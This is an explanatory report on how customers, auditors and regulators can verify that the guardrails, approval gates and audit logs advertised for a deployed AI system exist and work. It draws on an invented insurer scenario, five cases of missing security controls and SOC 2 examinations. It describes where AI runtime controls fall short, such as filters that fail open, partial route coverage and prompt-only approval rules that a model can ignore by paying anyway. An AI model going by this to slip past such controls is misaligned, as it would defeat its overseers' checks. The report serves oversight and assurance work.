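# How to verify that the runtime controls advertised for a deployed AI system exist and work

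## What counts as a runtime control, and what has to be checked?

A runtime control is a safeguard that acts while an AI system is in use. Runtime controls sit outside the model, in ordinary software and in the working procedures of the people who run it, whereas training builds safeguards into the model by shaping what it tends to write. Vendors mostly advertise three kinds of runtime control. A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks or changes some of them. A tool call is the model's request for other software to do something, such as fetch a file or send a payment. An approval gate holds an action until a person or a separate system allows it. An audit log records what a system did so that others can check it later.

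According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine safety training with input filters, output filters and other monitors, and some of these safeguards have a much better record in real use than others. The people who depend on these controls usually cannot see them. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* that a careless or dishonest developer can skip the guardrail it advertises, or run an altered version, and the user cannot tell. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers therefore need reliable ways to verify that promised safeguards exist and to notice when they are missing.

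In the invented example used throughout, an insurer buys an AI assistant that handles claims. The vendor promises that a filter stops the assistant from disclosing other customers' data, that the system logs every tool call, and that payments above $5,000 need human approval.

### The path of one request

Suppose a policyholder writes to the assistant to ask when the insurer will pay $7,200 for a flooded kitchen. With every control in place, the request travels like this:

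policyholder → input filter → model → tool-call check → approval gate → tool → tool-response check → model → output filter → policyholder

The order follows real products fairly closely. Microsoft's overview of guardrails for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four places where a guardrail can act on an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling tools): the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The vendor's privacy filter would most naturally act on the final output, where another customer's details would leave the system. It could also act on the tool's response and stop the details from reaching the model at all.

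The model may repeat the middle steps of the path several times. It first calls a tool to fetch the claim file, and later calls another to make the payment. The payment exceeds $5,000, so the gate should hold it. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes how such a hold works in the company's software. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, the application collects a decision to approve or reject, and the same run resumes from its saved state. Such gates are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems with at least one, most of which ask the user to approve individual commands or calls.

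The log covers the whole path but doesn't block anything. It is useful afterwards, when someone wants to know which files the assistant opened or who approved the $7,200. Microsoft has published a control specification for agents that includes a logging and audit checkpoint at the end of a session. The insurer's vendor promised more than an end-of-session record when it said the system logs every call.

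### Things that resemble a control

If the insurer asks the assistant about another customer's claim and the assistant declines, the refusal may come from the model's training rather than the filter. Models learn to refuse some requests, and those refusals can read exactly like a filter's.

Technical details in the response sometimes distinguish a block by a runtime control from a refusal by the model itself. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that on its Azure OpenAI service, a blocked prompt returns an error, and a blocked answer includes a field that names the content filter as the reason it stopped. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a request declined by one of the company's safety classifiers returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". A refusal by the model has the same stop reason, and a separate Anthropic guide tells developers to check a category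 field to learn which classifier acted. People who have access only to the chat window can't see any of these details.

Even developers cannot always tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model itself. Yoshioka (2025), a customer writing on Microsoft's support forum, had turned off every content filter and still got "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" in reply to the Japanese word for a kind of bean-paste pancake. The same word in a different spelling went through. The model had probably learned the refusal in training, though the wording of the reply was not enough to confirm this. The difference matters to the insurer because a learned refusal can disappear with the next version of the model or a different phrasing of the question, and it is no evidence that the filter in the contract is running.

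A prompt instruction can also look like an approval gate. The vendor could tell the assistant in its prompt to ask a claims manager before paying more than $5,000, and the assistant would usually ask. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that such an instruction makes a violation less likely, but no mechanism prevents the action if the model goes ahead anyway. They contrast this with access control, under which an agent without permission to send email cannot send it. Anthropic likewise explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, that the surrounding software enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt affect only what the model attempts. So a demonstration in which the assistant asks for approval proves little. The insurer needs to know whether the payment system would have released the money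 without that approval.

Some guardrails also detect problems without blocking them. In Foundry, a control on a model can be set to annotate, which labels the problem but lets the response through, or to annotate and block. Both settings are useful, and a vendor could describe either as "filtering". *CAVA* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions, sensibly says that nobody should market a system that only observes as equivalent to one that can stop an action before it takes effect.

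### Five questions

Assessors of ordinary computer systems already have a test for controls. In NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the US standards agency asks whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". AI systems have many ways in and change often, so it helps to divide that test further:

1. Does the control exist, and is it switched on?
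2. Does all relevant traffic pass through it? The share that does is the control's coverage.
3. Did it work as described throughout the period in question? Auditors call this operating effectiveness.
4. Does it stop what it is meant to stop?
5. Will the earlier answers still be true after the next change? A change that makes them untrue is called drift.

A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 customers had a data-protection rule that was supposed to keep Copilot Chat, the built-in assistant, away from emails labelled confidential. The rule was on, and an administrator who checked the settings page would have found nothing wrong. But a coding error let Copilot pick up labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, while other folders seem to have been unaffected, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot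 Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers reported the fault on January 21, and Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* noted that messages in those two folders can contain whole threads, including incoming mail. Microsoft replied that nobody had seen a summary of a message they could not already open, as CPO Magazine reported. That matters for judging the harm, but the rule still failed to cover those two folders.

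It can be hard to tell from a settings page whether a control is on. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the guardrail on the agent's model. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose guardrail scans for violent content only in the user's input and the final output. The agent's tool calls and the tools' responses are then not scanned for it, whatever the model's settings. A few controls still in preview, such as the one for groundedness (whether an answer rests on the supplied documents), have no effect when a customer applies them to an agent, but they remain in the guardrail's configuration and would appear in a screenshot of it.

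A control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where someone has placed it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) start from this limit, identify 15 kinds of path by which an agent's decision can take effect, and work out which of them a control can check from each of several common positions. OpenAI also warns developers that agent-level guardrails "don't run everywhere". Where several agents hand work to each other, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer. The insurer should also ask which routes to the model each control covers. The vendor may have put the privacy filter on the web app but forgotten the programming interface that the insurer's call centre uses.

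A control that is enabled on every route can still fail for an hour. If Azure OpenAI's content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the response has a success status with an error message in one of its fields. This is defensible for many applications, since the alternative is an outage, but it may be the wrong choice for an insurer that holds medical claims. A customer who keeps the full responses can use the error messages to count the unfiltered requests. An inspection on a single day would probably miss these failures, which is why auditors look at a period of months in some SOC 2 examinations (an accountant's examination of a service company's controls).

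A filter that runs every time may still work poorly. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, on a public set of chat messages. It caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results cover only one classifier and one dataset, and detecting policy numbers is easier than detecting harm in general. Filters do worse under deliberate attack, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. Approval gates can also be ineffective. Kaptein and colleagues observe that a reviewer with too much context to read and too little time may approve requests without properly checking them, in which case the gate briefly delays payments without stopping any.

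All of these answers become less reliable over time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and the software around them. Changes made elsewhere in the system can also affect a control. For example, a Foundry agent with no guardrail of its own inherits its model's guardrail, so an engineer who edits that guardrail for another project also changes the agent's protection.

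### Claims that a test could contradict

Vendors make claims about runtime controls in system cards (a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards), safety frameworks (a company's policy for severe risks), product pages, "trust" pages on security and privacy, and contracts. Claims written for a wider audience tend to be worded more loosely.

Microsoft, for instance, writes in an article on building secure agents that its built-in filters and checks "reduce unsafe outcomes". This is very likely true, but it is nearly impossible to refute because it leaves open which outcomes count as unsafe, how much they fall, compared with what, and on which traffic. Safety frameworks can be even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's statement that it "should only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective". This states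 an intention. The reviewers scored the framework at 10% for proof that the safeguards were sufficient, because they found none, and at zero for third-party checks, which it didn't mention.

A specific claim can also be too broad. On its product page for the Foundry Control Plane, Microsoft invites customers to "enforce runtime controls at every stage of agent execution". But according to the technical overview, guardrails for agents are in preview and apply only to agents developed in Foundry's own agent service, not to other agents registered in the Control Plane.

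The insurer's vendor says that "a filter stops disclosure of other customers' data". A testable version, with invented figures, might read:

> Throughout 2027, every reply the assistant sends on the web, in the phone app or through the API first passes through the output filter. The filter withholds any reply that contains another customer's name, address, policy number or claim details, unless that customer is a party to the same claim. If the filter does not run, the assistant sends nothing. In monthly tests with made-up customer records, the filter withholds at least 99% of the replies that contain them. The vendor gives ten days' notice of any change to the filter, the model or the channels.

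Evidence could now show each sentence of the draft to be false. The 99% may be the wrong number for this insurer, but because it is specific, the two sides can argue about it before they sign. A filter that withheld every reply would still pass, so the insurer would also want a limit on the share of ordinary replies that the filter wrongly withholds.

### Who can see what

The insurer, as the customer, sees the assistant's replies and any technical fields that come with them. It can send test requests, read the settings the vendor exposes and ask for an export of the log. It normally cannot read the vendor's code or prompts, which vendors treat as trade secrets, and it cannot easily tell whether an exported log is complete.

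An auditor can get more evidence, but only what the vendor agrees to provide, which might include configurations, source code, internal outage records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI developers still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Deeper access usually comes through individually negotiated contracts, and the developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company chooses to disclose.

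A regulator's access depends on its legal powers. Where a statute allows it, the regulator can demand documents that the vendor would never show a customer and compare them with the advertising. But it often arrives after a complaint or an incident and has to rely on whatever records the vendor kept. If nobody recorded when the privacy filter was down, the regulator can't get that information through a legal order. The insurer can check the $5,000 limit more easily than either of them, because the payments leave its own bank account and the bank records each one.

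## How have advertised security controls turned out to be missing?

Companies advertised security controls long before they sold AI assistants, and some of those claims have ended up before regulators and courts. The case files record what the company promised, what investigators say it had in place, and how somebody noticed the difference. Between them, they suggest six ways in which an advertised control can be missing, illustrated here with the insurer's privacy filter:

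- Nobody built it. The vendor advertises a filter and has none.
- It exists but is switched off.
- It covers some routes only, such as the web app but not the programming interface.
- It has decayed. The filter worked until an update broke it.
- It behaves differently under test. The filter runs only for accounts that the vendor knows auditors use.
- The description misleads. The filter works as designed, but it looks only for policy numbers, and the vendor calls it "full privacy protection".

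Real cases don't always fit one type. The table sorts five of them and gives the question from the previous section that would have exposed each gap.

| Case | Claim | Type of gap | Question that would have exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoom, 2016–2020 | Meetings have end-to-end encryption | Misleading description; some routes only | Does the advertised control exist? |
| Georgia Tech, to 2021 (alleged) | The campus scores 98 out of 110 for security | Never installed; switched off; some systems only; misleading description | Does it exist, and does it cover everything? |
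| Volkswagen, model years 2009–2015 | Diesel cars meet US emissions limits | Different behaviour under test | Did it work throughout the period, in ordinary use? |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Copilot leaves confidential emails alone | Some routes only | Does it cover everything? |
| SolarWinds, to 2020 (disputed) | The company enforces access and password rules | Unresolved | Did it work throughout the period? |

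### Zoom's end-to-end encryption

From at least June 2016, Zoom told users that its video meetings had end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in the meeting hold the keys and the company carrying the data cannot read it. The Intercept (2020) reported on March 31 that the claim appeared on Zoom's website, in its security white paper and in the app. Zoom actually used transport encryption, which protects data between the user and Zoom's servers but does not prevent Zoom from reading it.

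A Zoom spokesperson defended the wording, telling The Intercept that "end to end" referred to the connection between one "Zoom end point" and another, apparently counting the company's own servers as end points. Gruber (2020), a technology blogger, replied that the term "is not open to interpretation". Zoom also said that it had never built a way to decrypt live meetings for the authorities. That may well have been true, but users still had to trust Zoom not to use the keys it held, and the end-to-end encryption it had advertised is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

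Zoom's documentation promised 256-bit encryption keys, but the company's explanations left out technical details that an outsider would need to check its encryption. Researchers at the University of Toronto therefore examined the encryption themselves for Citizen Lab's *Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto* (2020) and found 128-bit keys.

In November 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against Zoom and a proposed settlement. The complaint alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to the content of customers' meetings, and that part of the encryption was weaker than promised. According to Commsrisk's *Zoom ‘Undermined’ Security of Users; Settles with FTC*, Zoom did provide end-to-end encryption for meetings that customers hosted on their own servers with a product called Connector. A genuine demonstration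 of end-to-end encryption on Connector would therefore not have shown whether the meetings that most people held had it.

In its complaint, the FTC also alleged that Zoom left some meeting recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days before moving them to secure storage. Zoom had told some users that it encrypted recordings as soon as the meetings ended. Zoom's claim was specific enough that an auditor with access to those servers could have checked it in minutes by looking at a recording made that morning.

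Zoom's encryption was switched on, but it was not the end-to-end encryption Zoom advertised. An assessor who asked only whether encryption was on would have missed this. The assessor needed to establish exactly which control was advertised and then ask whether that control existed. For end-to-end encryption, asking who holds the keys is enough.

The settlement barred Zoom from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices. It also required Zoom to run a security programme and have it reviewed every two years by an independent assessor, whom the FTC can approve or reject. Two of the five commissioners dissented. The FTC made the order final in early 2021. Zoom neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid no fine, but each later breach of the order could cost it up to $43,280.

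### Georgia Tech's score of 98

Zoom at least encrypted its meetings. At Georgia Tech, according to the US government, some of the required software was not there at all.

American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. In December 2020, contractors assessed themselves, subtracted points for any requirements they had not implemented, and sent the score to the Pentagon, which would not award a contract without one. That month, Georgia Tech and its contracting arm reported a score of 98 for the whole campus.

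The government sued in August 2024. The Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology* gives two reasons for calling the score of 98 false: Georgia Tech had no campus-wide computer system to which a single score could apply, and the score was for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that would never hold defence information. The Astrolavos Lab, one of the laboratories that did hold such information, allegedly ran no antivirus software until December 2021. The government said the university had approved this to satisfy the professor in charge.

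The complaint by Craig and Koza (2022), in *US ex rel Craig v. Georgia Tech Research Corp*, gives the fullest account of how the gap came to light. Both worked on the university's cybersecurity team. In November 2021, somebody asked Koza, the team's principal engineer, to open the lab's servers to the internet. While preparing the change, he saw that the servers lacked the malware-detection software that the university required everywhere. The lab's system administrator said the lab's security plan exempted it from the requirement, but the compliance team told Koza that no such exemption existed. The administrator then sent the plan, which stated that the lab did not use the software.

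The gap was therefore recorded in a plan that the university's own assessors had helped to write. For the anti-malware requirement, the plan listed a different safeguard, a firewall that could scan traffic for malicious code. The assessors recorded that they had observed every relevant system behind this firewall "at all times". Craig and Koza say this was untrue because most of the listed systems were on a network with no firewall when the assessors signed. They also say that the firewall that arrived in 2021 did not have its malware scanning turned on.

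Craig and Koza suspect that the assessors signed such a statement because they saw evidence that the lab owned a firewall and that some machines were behind it. The system administrators chose which evidence to show, whereas a proper assessment would have drawn a random sample. The same lab's plan listed FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, as a protection against malware, but disk encryption does nothing to stop malware. The assessors also accepted plans from several labs in which users ended their sessions by hand, although sessions were required to end automatically. The word "automatically" was in brackets, which the assessors took to mean it was optional.

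The complaint also describes some lapses after the initial compliance work. The compliance team did not return to one lab after finishing its paperwork, and a security incident in early 2022 revealed that another lab had moved machines to a different network without updating its plan or inventory. Checking that plan against the network again would have exposed the mismatch.

These are allegations by two employees who stood to receive a share of any money recovered and also accused the university of retaliating against them. But the complaint quotes emails from the time. In one, sent in December 2021, seven months before he sued, Craig reported the missing software to the contracts office.

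Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* of September 2025, Georgia Tech's contracting arm agreed to pay $875,000, half of it as restitution, and the government agreed to pass $201,250 to the two whistleblowers. The contracts were worth more than $30 million. The contracting arm "strictly denies" the allegations, and no court ruled on liability. Georgia Tech generally argued that some of the rules didn't apply because the contracts were for basic research, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025). That argument doesn't address whether the lab's servers had the controls.

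The settlement required no corrective action, as Report on Research Compliance also noted, so a customer can't tell from the end of the case how secure the lab is today.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because software in the engine's computer ran the emissions controls in full when it detected a test. In the US test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. The software detected this from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. On the road, it cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. The US Environmental Protection Agency described this in a notice of violation on September 18, 2015.

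The first evidence came from engineers who were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. The university's engineers put portable measuring equipment into three cars and drove them on American roads. Two were Volkswagens that had passed the test on rollers, but on the road one exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment and the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

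The engineers published these results in May 2014, but the cause emerged only 16 months later. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions explained the figures, and it recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still exceeded emissions limits. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests, after officials made clear that they would not approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation.

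None of the five questions would have exposed this gap if the assessor had relied on laboratory tests, because the controls existed, were on, and cut emissions whenever an official was measuring. Asking whether they worked throughout the period, and taking the evidence from normal use, exposed the gap. The software could recognise the test because the procedure was public and never varied. An AI vendor could recognise an audit more easily, by looking up which account belongs to the auditor. The insurer is therefore better off sending its test requests from ordinary policyholder accounts, on days that the vendor doesn't know about.

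Unlike Zoom and Georgia Tech, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, in March 2017, and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

The Copilot fault described in the previous section, in which the assistant summarised labelled emails from two mail folders, did not last long after customers complained. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in February 2026. When the press reported the fault in the middle of that month, the company had still not said how many customers were affected.

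Microsoft defended its access controls but accepted that Copilot should have excluded the labelled messages. Both statements can be true because access controls limit who may open a message, while a separate control determines whether the assistant may process it. A law firm might label an email to stop an AI system from summarising it, even for the lawyer who wrote it.

This is one of the gaps that affect only some routes. It may also be a case of decay, if the coding error came in with a later update. For a customer, the remedy is much the same either way. An administrator could have put a harmless labelled message in every mail folder, asked Copilot to summarise each one, and found the fault in an afternoon without Microsoft's help. Testing only a message in the inbox would probably have missed it.

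Microsoft acknowledged the fault, so nobody had to argue over whether the control had failed. Its acknowledgment concerned how the product behaved and was not an admission of legal liability.

### SolarWinds and the Security Statement

SolarWinds is the least certain of the five cases, though people often cite it as proved. The company sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. In late 2020, some of its customers discovered that hackers working for a foreign state had put malicious code into Orion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of security in October 2023. Part of the case concerned the Security Statement, a page on the company's website that described its safeguards to customers. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had not followed the practices described there, including its rules on passwords and system access.

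SolarWinds (2023) "categorically" denied the allegations. It said that it had appropriate controls before the attack and that the SEC had taken snippets of internal documents and conversations out of context.

In July 2024, the judge dismissed most of the case but allowed the claims about access controls and passwords in the Security Statement to proceed. The ruling did not establish that those allegations were true, because at that stage a judge assumes they are and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The evidence is weighed later, and this case never reached trial.

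In April 2025, SolarWinds asked for judgment in its favour, arguing that the SEC now admitted the company had "routinely implemented each of the challenged policies", according to MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025). This was the company's reading of a joint statement of facts, and the SEC opposed the motion. The two sides reached a tentative settlement in July. On November 20, the SEC dropped the case for good, with no finding of liability and no admission. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of the agency's discretion and gives no view on whether the Security Statement was accurate.

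A trial might not have clearly settled whether the controls worked, either. The SEC would have had to show that the defendants deceived investors, at least negligently. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* calls this a particularly high hurdle, because the head of security had not drafted the statement and the company had published it for customers nearly a year before it sold shares to the public. A jury could have cleared both defendants on those grounds alone.

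The argument over the word "routinely" matters more for anyone checking controls. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts and 950 of them follow its password policy. The company can say, with some justification, that it routinely enforces the policy. An investigator who searches its files can find 50 violations and a worried email about each. Neither side has to be lying, because "we enforce strong passwords" doesn't specify how many exceptions would make it false. The dispute is about operating effectiveness, and an auditor could have narrowed it at the time by drawing a random sample of accounts over a stated period and counting the exceptions. Instead, the parties had to reconstruct the answer from old documents five years later.

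### How the gaps came to light

| Case | Who noticed | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoom | Journalists and outside researchers | The company's own claims, compared with its technology |
| Georgia Tech | An employee, who became a whistleblower | Missing software on the lab's servers, then the lab's security plan |
| Volkswagen | University engineers | Measurements on the road |
| Copilot | Customers | Summaries that the rule should have prevented |
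| SolarWinds (disputed) | A regulator, after a breach | Internal documents and messages |

Routine audits exposed none of the five cases. In two of them, a routine check had found nothing wrong. Georgia Tech's assessors passed the lab, and Volkswagen's cars passed the official test. In both checks, the organisation being examined could control or predict what the examiner would see.

Publicly known cases don show how often audits catch missing controls. When an auditor finds that a control is off, the company normally switches it on and nobody outside hears about it, so the cases that become public are mostly those in which the ordinary checks failed or never happened. They also over-represent large organisations and claims that somebody had a legal reason to pursue.

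The breach at SolarWinds led investigators to the company's files, but it did not show that the Security Statement was false, because attackers sometimes get past controls that work as described. A missing control can also go unnoticed for years if nobody attacks. Zoom had claimed to offer end-to-end encryption for almost four years before The Intercept's report, and Volkswagen had sold the affected cars for even longer. Customers didn't see anything go wrong in either case. A meeting without end-to-end encryption, for example, looks and sounds the same as one with it.

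The insurer is in a similar position with its privacy filter. If the assistant never mixes up two customers' files, its replies are the same whether the filter is working or missing. An employee of the vendor might notice the difference, as Koza did, but would have less reason to report it, because the insurer is spending its own money. Koza was rewarded under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over false claims for government money.

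## What does a SOC 2 report show about an AI system?

When a customer asks a software company to prove that its controls work, the company often sends a SOC 2 report. In it, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the controls and, in the fuller version, lists the tests behind the opinion and their results. These reports date from 2011, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Cloud hosts and payroll processors use them to reassure customers, and AI vendors now offer them too. Suppose the insurer asks its vendor about the privacy filter, the log and the payment limit, and the vendor sends a SOC 2 report with a clean opinion.

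### How the examination works

The vendor's management first writes a description of its system, covering the services, software, people, data and controls, and the company's promises to customers. Management also signs an assertion, a formal statement that the description is accurate and that the controls are good enough for the company to keep those promises. The accountant then gathers evidence and reports on whether management is right, which accountants call attestation.

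Management therefore has a lot of influence over what the accountant looks at. The accountant can object to a misleading description but mostly tests the controls that management lists. If the vendor describes a "claims platform" and leaves out the AI assistant that runs on it, the accountant may never test the assistant.

The accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories:

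- Security: the company protects the system against unauthorised access and misuse.
- Availability: customers can reach the system as promised.
- Processing integrity: the system processes data completely, accurately, on time and only with authorisation.
- Confidentiality: the company protects information it has agreed to keep confidential.
- Privacy: the company handles personal information as it has promised.

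Only Security is mandatory, as Control Institute's *Availability Criteria (A1)* explains. The company chooses whether to add the others. The insurer would hope to see Confidentiality or Privacy because of the filter, and Processing integrity because of the payment limit.

The criteria are broad. One, for example, covers whether the company authorises, tests and approves changes to its software. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion as examples of what a good control might address. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* gives one from 2022, which is that nobody should be able to approve or test their own change. The company designs its own controls to meet each criterion, so two vendors can satisfy the same one in quite different ways.

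For a Type 1 report, the accountant considers whether the controls, as designed on a single date, would meet the criteria if they worked as described. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three months to a year. A vendor could switch its filter on for a Type 1 examination and off a week later, and the report would still be accurate, so the insurer should insist on Type 2.

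Accountants have four ways to test a control. For the payment limit, they would look like this:

- Inquiry: the accountant asks a claims manager how approvals work.
- Observation: the accountant watches the manager approve a payment.
- Inspection: the accountant takes a sample of payments above $5,000 and looks for an approval that came before each one.
- Reperformance: the accountant runs the control independently, for example by submitting a $6,000 payment without approval in a copy of the system to see whether the gate holds it.

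Inquiry is the weakest of these, and professional standards don't allow an accountant to conclude from inquiry alone that a control worked. The Journal of Accountancy warns that a rushed examination may still rely too heavily on the client's word. Observation has the same weakness as the tests in the Volkswagen case, because the manager knows somebody is watching.

Accountants often test an automated control only once. They reason that software does the same thing every time until somebody changes it, and they check separately that nobody can change it without approval. A single test is reasonable for a rule that compares a payment with $5,000, but much less convincing for a filter built on a classifier, which may catch one customer's address and miss the next, or for a filter that lets replies through when it is overloaded.

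### Exceptions, the opinion and what falls outside it

When a test fails, the accountant records an exception, such as "for 2 of 25 payments, the approval came after the payment". The accountant decides whether the exceptions are serious enough to affect the opinion. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the description was fair and the controls met the criteria in all material respects. A qualified opinion means the same except for a problem the accountant names. An adverse opinion means the problems are serious and widespread. An accountant who could not get enough evidence may disclaim any opinion.

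A report with a clean opinion can still contain exceptions, because the accountant may judge them minor or find that another control made up for them. The insurer may disagree, for example if the two late approvals were for $90,000 each. It would learn about them only from the test results, not from the opinion at the front of the report.

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on one system for one date or period. The AICPA does not certify or approve the company, and it sets no pass mark. Some software firms that help companies prepare for the examination advertise "compliance", but according to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants never use that term in SOC 2 examinations. Only customers and others who know enough about the system may receive the report, so a visitor who sees a SOC 2 badge on a website can't check the report it refers to. The public version, called a SOC 3 report,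 leaves out the individual tests and results.

Subcontractors are a large gap in many reports. The insurer's vendor may well rent its model from another company and run everything on a third company's servers. The vendor can include those companies' controls in its own examination, but most vendors "carve them out". The vendor's description then names the subcontracted services and lists the controls it assumes the subcontractors have. The accountant checks how the vendor monitors its subcontractors, for example by reading their SOC 2 reports, but doesn't test their controls. If the privacy filter is a feature of the rented model service, the accountant hasn't tested it. The insurer would also need the model company's report and would have to check that it covers the filter.

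The report also lists controls that customers must run themselves. A typical one is closing the accounts of employees who leave. For an AI system, the list might include choosing the filter's settings and the approval limit. The opinion assumes that customers run these controls. So if the insurer's own administrator has to enter the $5,000 limit, the accountant may have tested a gate that works even though the insurer has left the limit blank.

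### The insurer's three promises in a clean report

The relevant lines of the vendor's Type 2 report might read as follows. They are invented, but the level of detail is realistic.

| Control, as the vendor describes it | Accountant's test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI features use content filtering to protect customer data | Inspected the filter's settings on one date | No exceptions |
| The system logs user and administrator activity | Inspected the logging settings of a sample of servers | No exceptions |
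| Payments above set limits need approval from authorised staff | Inspected approvals for 25 payments entered by claims staff | No exceptions |

All three lines could be true and the opinion could be clean without anybody having tested what the insurer was promised.

The settings inspection shows that a content filter was on that day. "Content filtering" might mean a filter for violent or hateful language, which wouldn't stop the assistant from revealing another customer's policy number. Even if it is the right filter, the inspection doesn't show whether replies sent through the programming interface pass through it or what happened on the other 364 days. Better evidence would include a sample of replies from every route across the whole year, each matched to a record of the filter's decision. The accountant could also run seeded tests, which put harmless, known cases into the live system.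 Here, those would be made-up customer records that the assistant should never disclose to anyone else. Complete evidence would also list the filter's outages and what the assistant did during each one.

The log in the second line records when people sign in and what administrators change. The vendor promised the insurer a record of every tool call by the assistant, which would be in a different log or at least a different part of this one. To test that promise, the accountant should take a sample of the assistant's requests from the records kept by the claims database and the payment system, then look for each one in the log. Sampling from the log itself would be easier but nearly useless for this test, because the sample couldn't include calls that the system failed to record.

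The third line comes closest, because the accountant examined real payments and found approvals. But the sample included only payments that claims staff entered on a screen, and the assistant sends payments through a payment tool. The accountant needs a complete list of payments above $5,000, including those the assistant started, which the insurer can provide from its bank records. For each payment sampled, the accountant would check that a named person approved it before the money left. Submitting an unapproved payment in a copy of the system would then show whether the gate stops it.

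The accountant in this example did nothing wrong. Management described three controls in general terms, and the accountant tested them in those terms.

The report still helps the insurer judge whether the controls stay in place. Good results on access and software changes are evidence that an engineer couldn't easily switch off the filter or raise the payment limit without a colleague's approval. If a report names the right control, a Type 2 examination also provides the count of exceptions that was missing in the SolarWinds dispute.

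### What the criteria contain about AI

As of August 2026, the SOC 2 criteria had no points of focus about AI. According to the consulting firm Tevora, the current framework consists of criteria from 2017 and points of focus that the AICPA revised in 2022. The revision came out that October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The audit firm Schellman acknowledges that the criteria were not meant to cover all AI risks.

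Accountants could still examine AI controls under the general criteria, but they had to decide for themselves which controls and evidence to look for. In *AI controls for SOC 2 reports*, for example, the accounting firm Baker Tilly places AI controls under Processing integrity and suggests that companies log errors in a model's output, monitor its accuracy and watch for anomalous behaviour. But Processing integrity is optional, and a vendor that leaves it out may have no obvious place for these controls. EY had developed in-house guidance for audit clients that use AI, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. Two accountants could therefore ask for different evidence about the same filter and both give a clean opinion.

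In late October 2026, the AICPA published a draft of new SOC 2 criteria, which Umesh (2026) summarises in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. The draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (the corruption of a model's training data), disclosure of AI-generated output, management of training data and the risks of automated decisions. Anyone can comment until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier.

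Some of these topics bear on the insurer's three promises. Prompt manipulation is a reason to have an input filter, and automated decisions are a reason to have an approval gate. But Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that under the AICPA's existing guidance, a company's controls don't have to address every point of focus, as long as they materially meet the criteria. Unless the AICPA changes that approach, a vendor could get a clean opinion under the new criteria even if nobody tested its output filter.

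In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for management's description of the system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These could matter just as much for AI, because a vendor that had to describe its models, guardrails and routes would find it harder to keep the assistant out of the examination.

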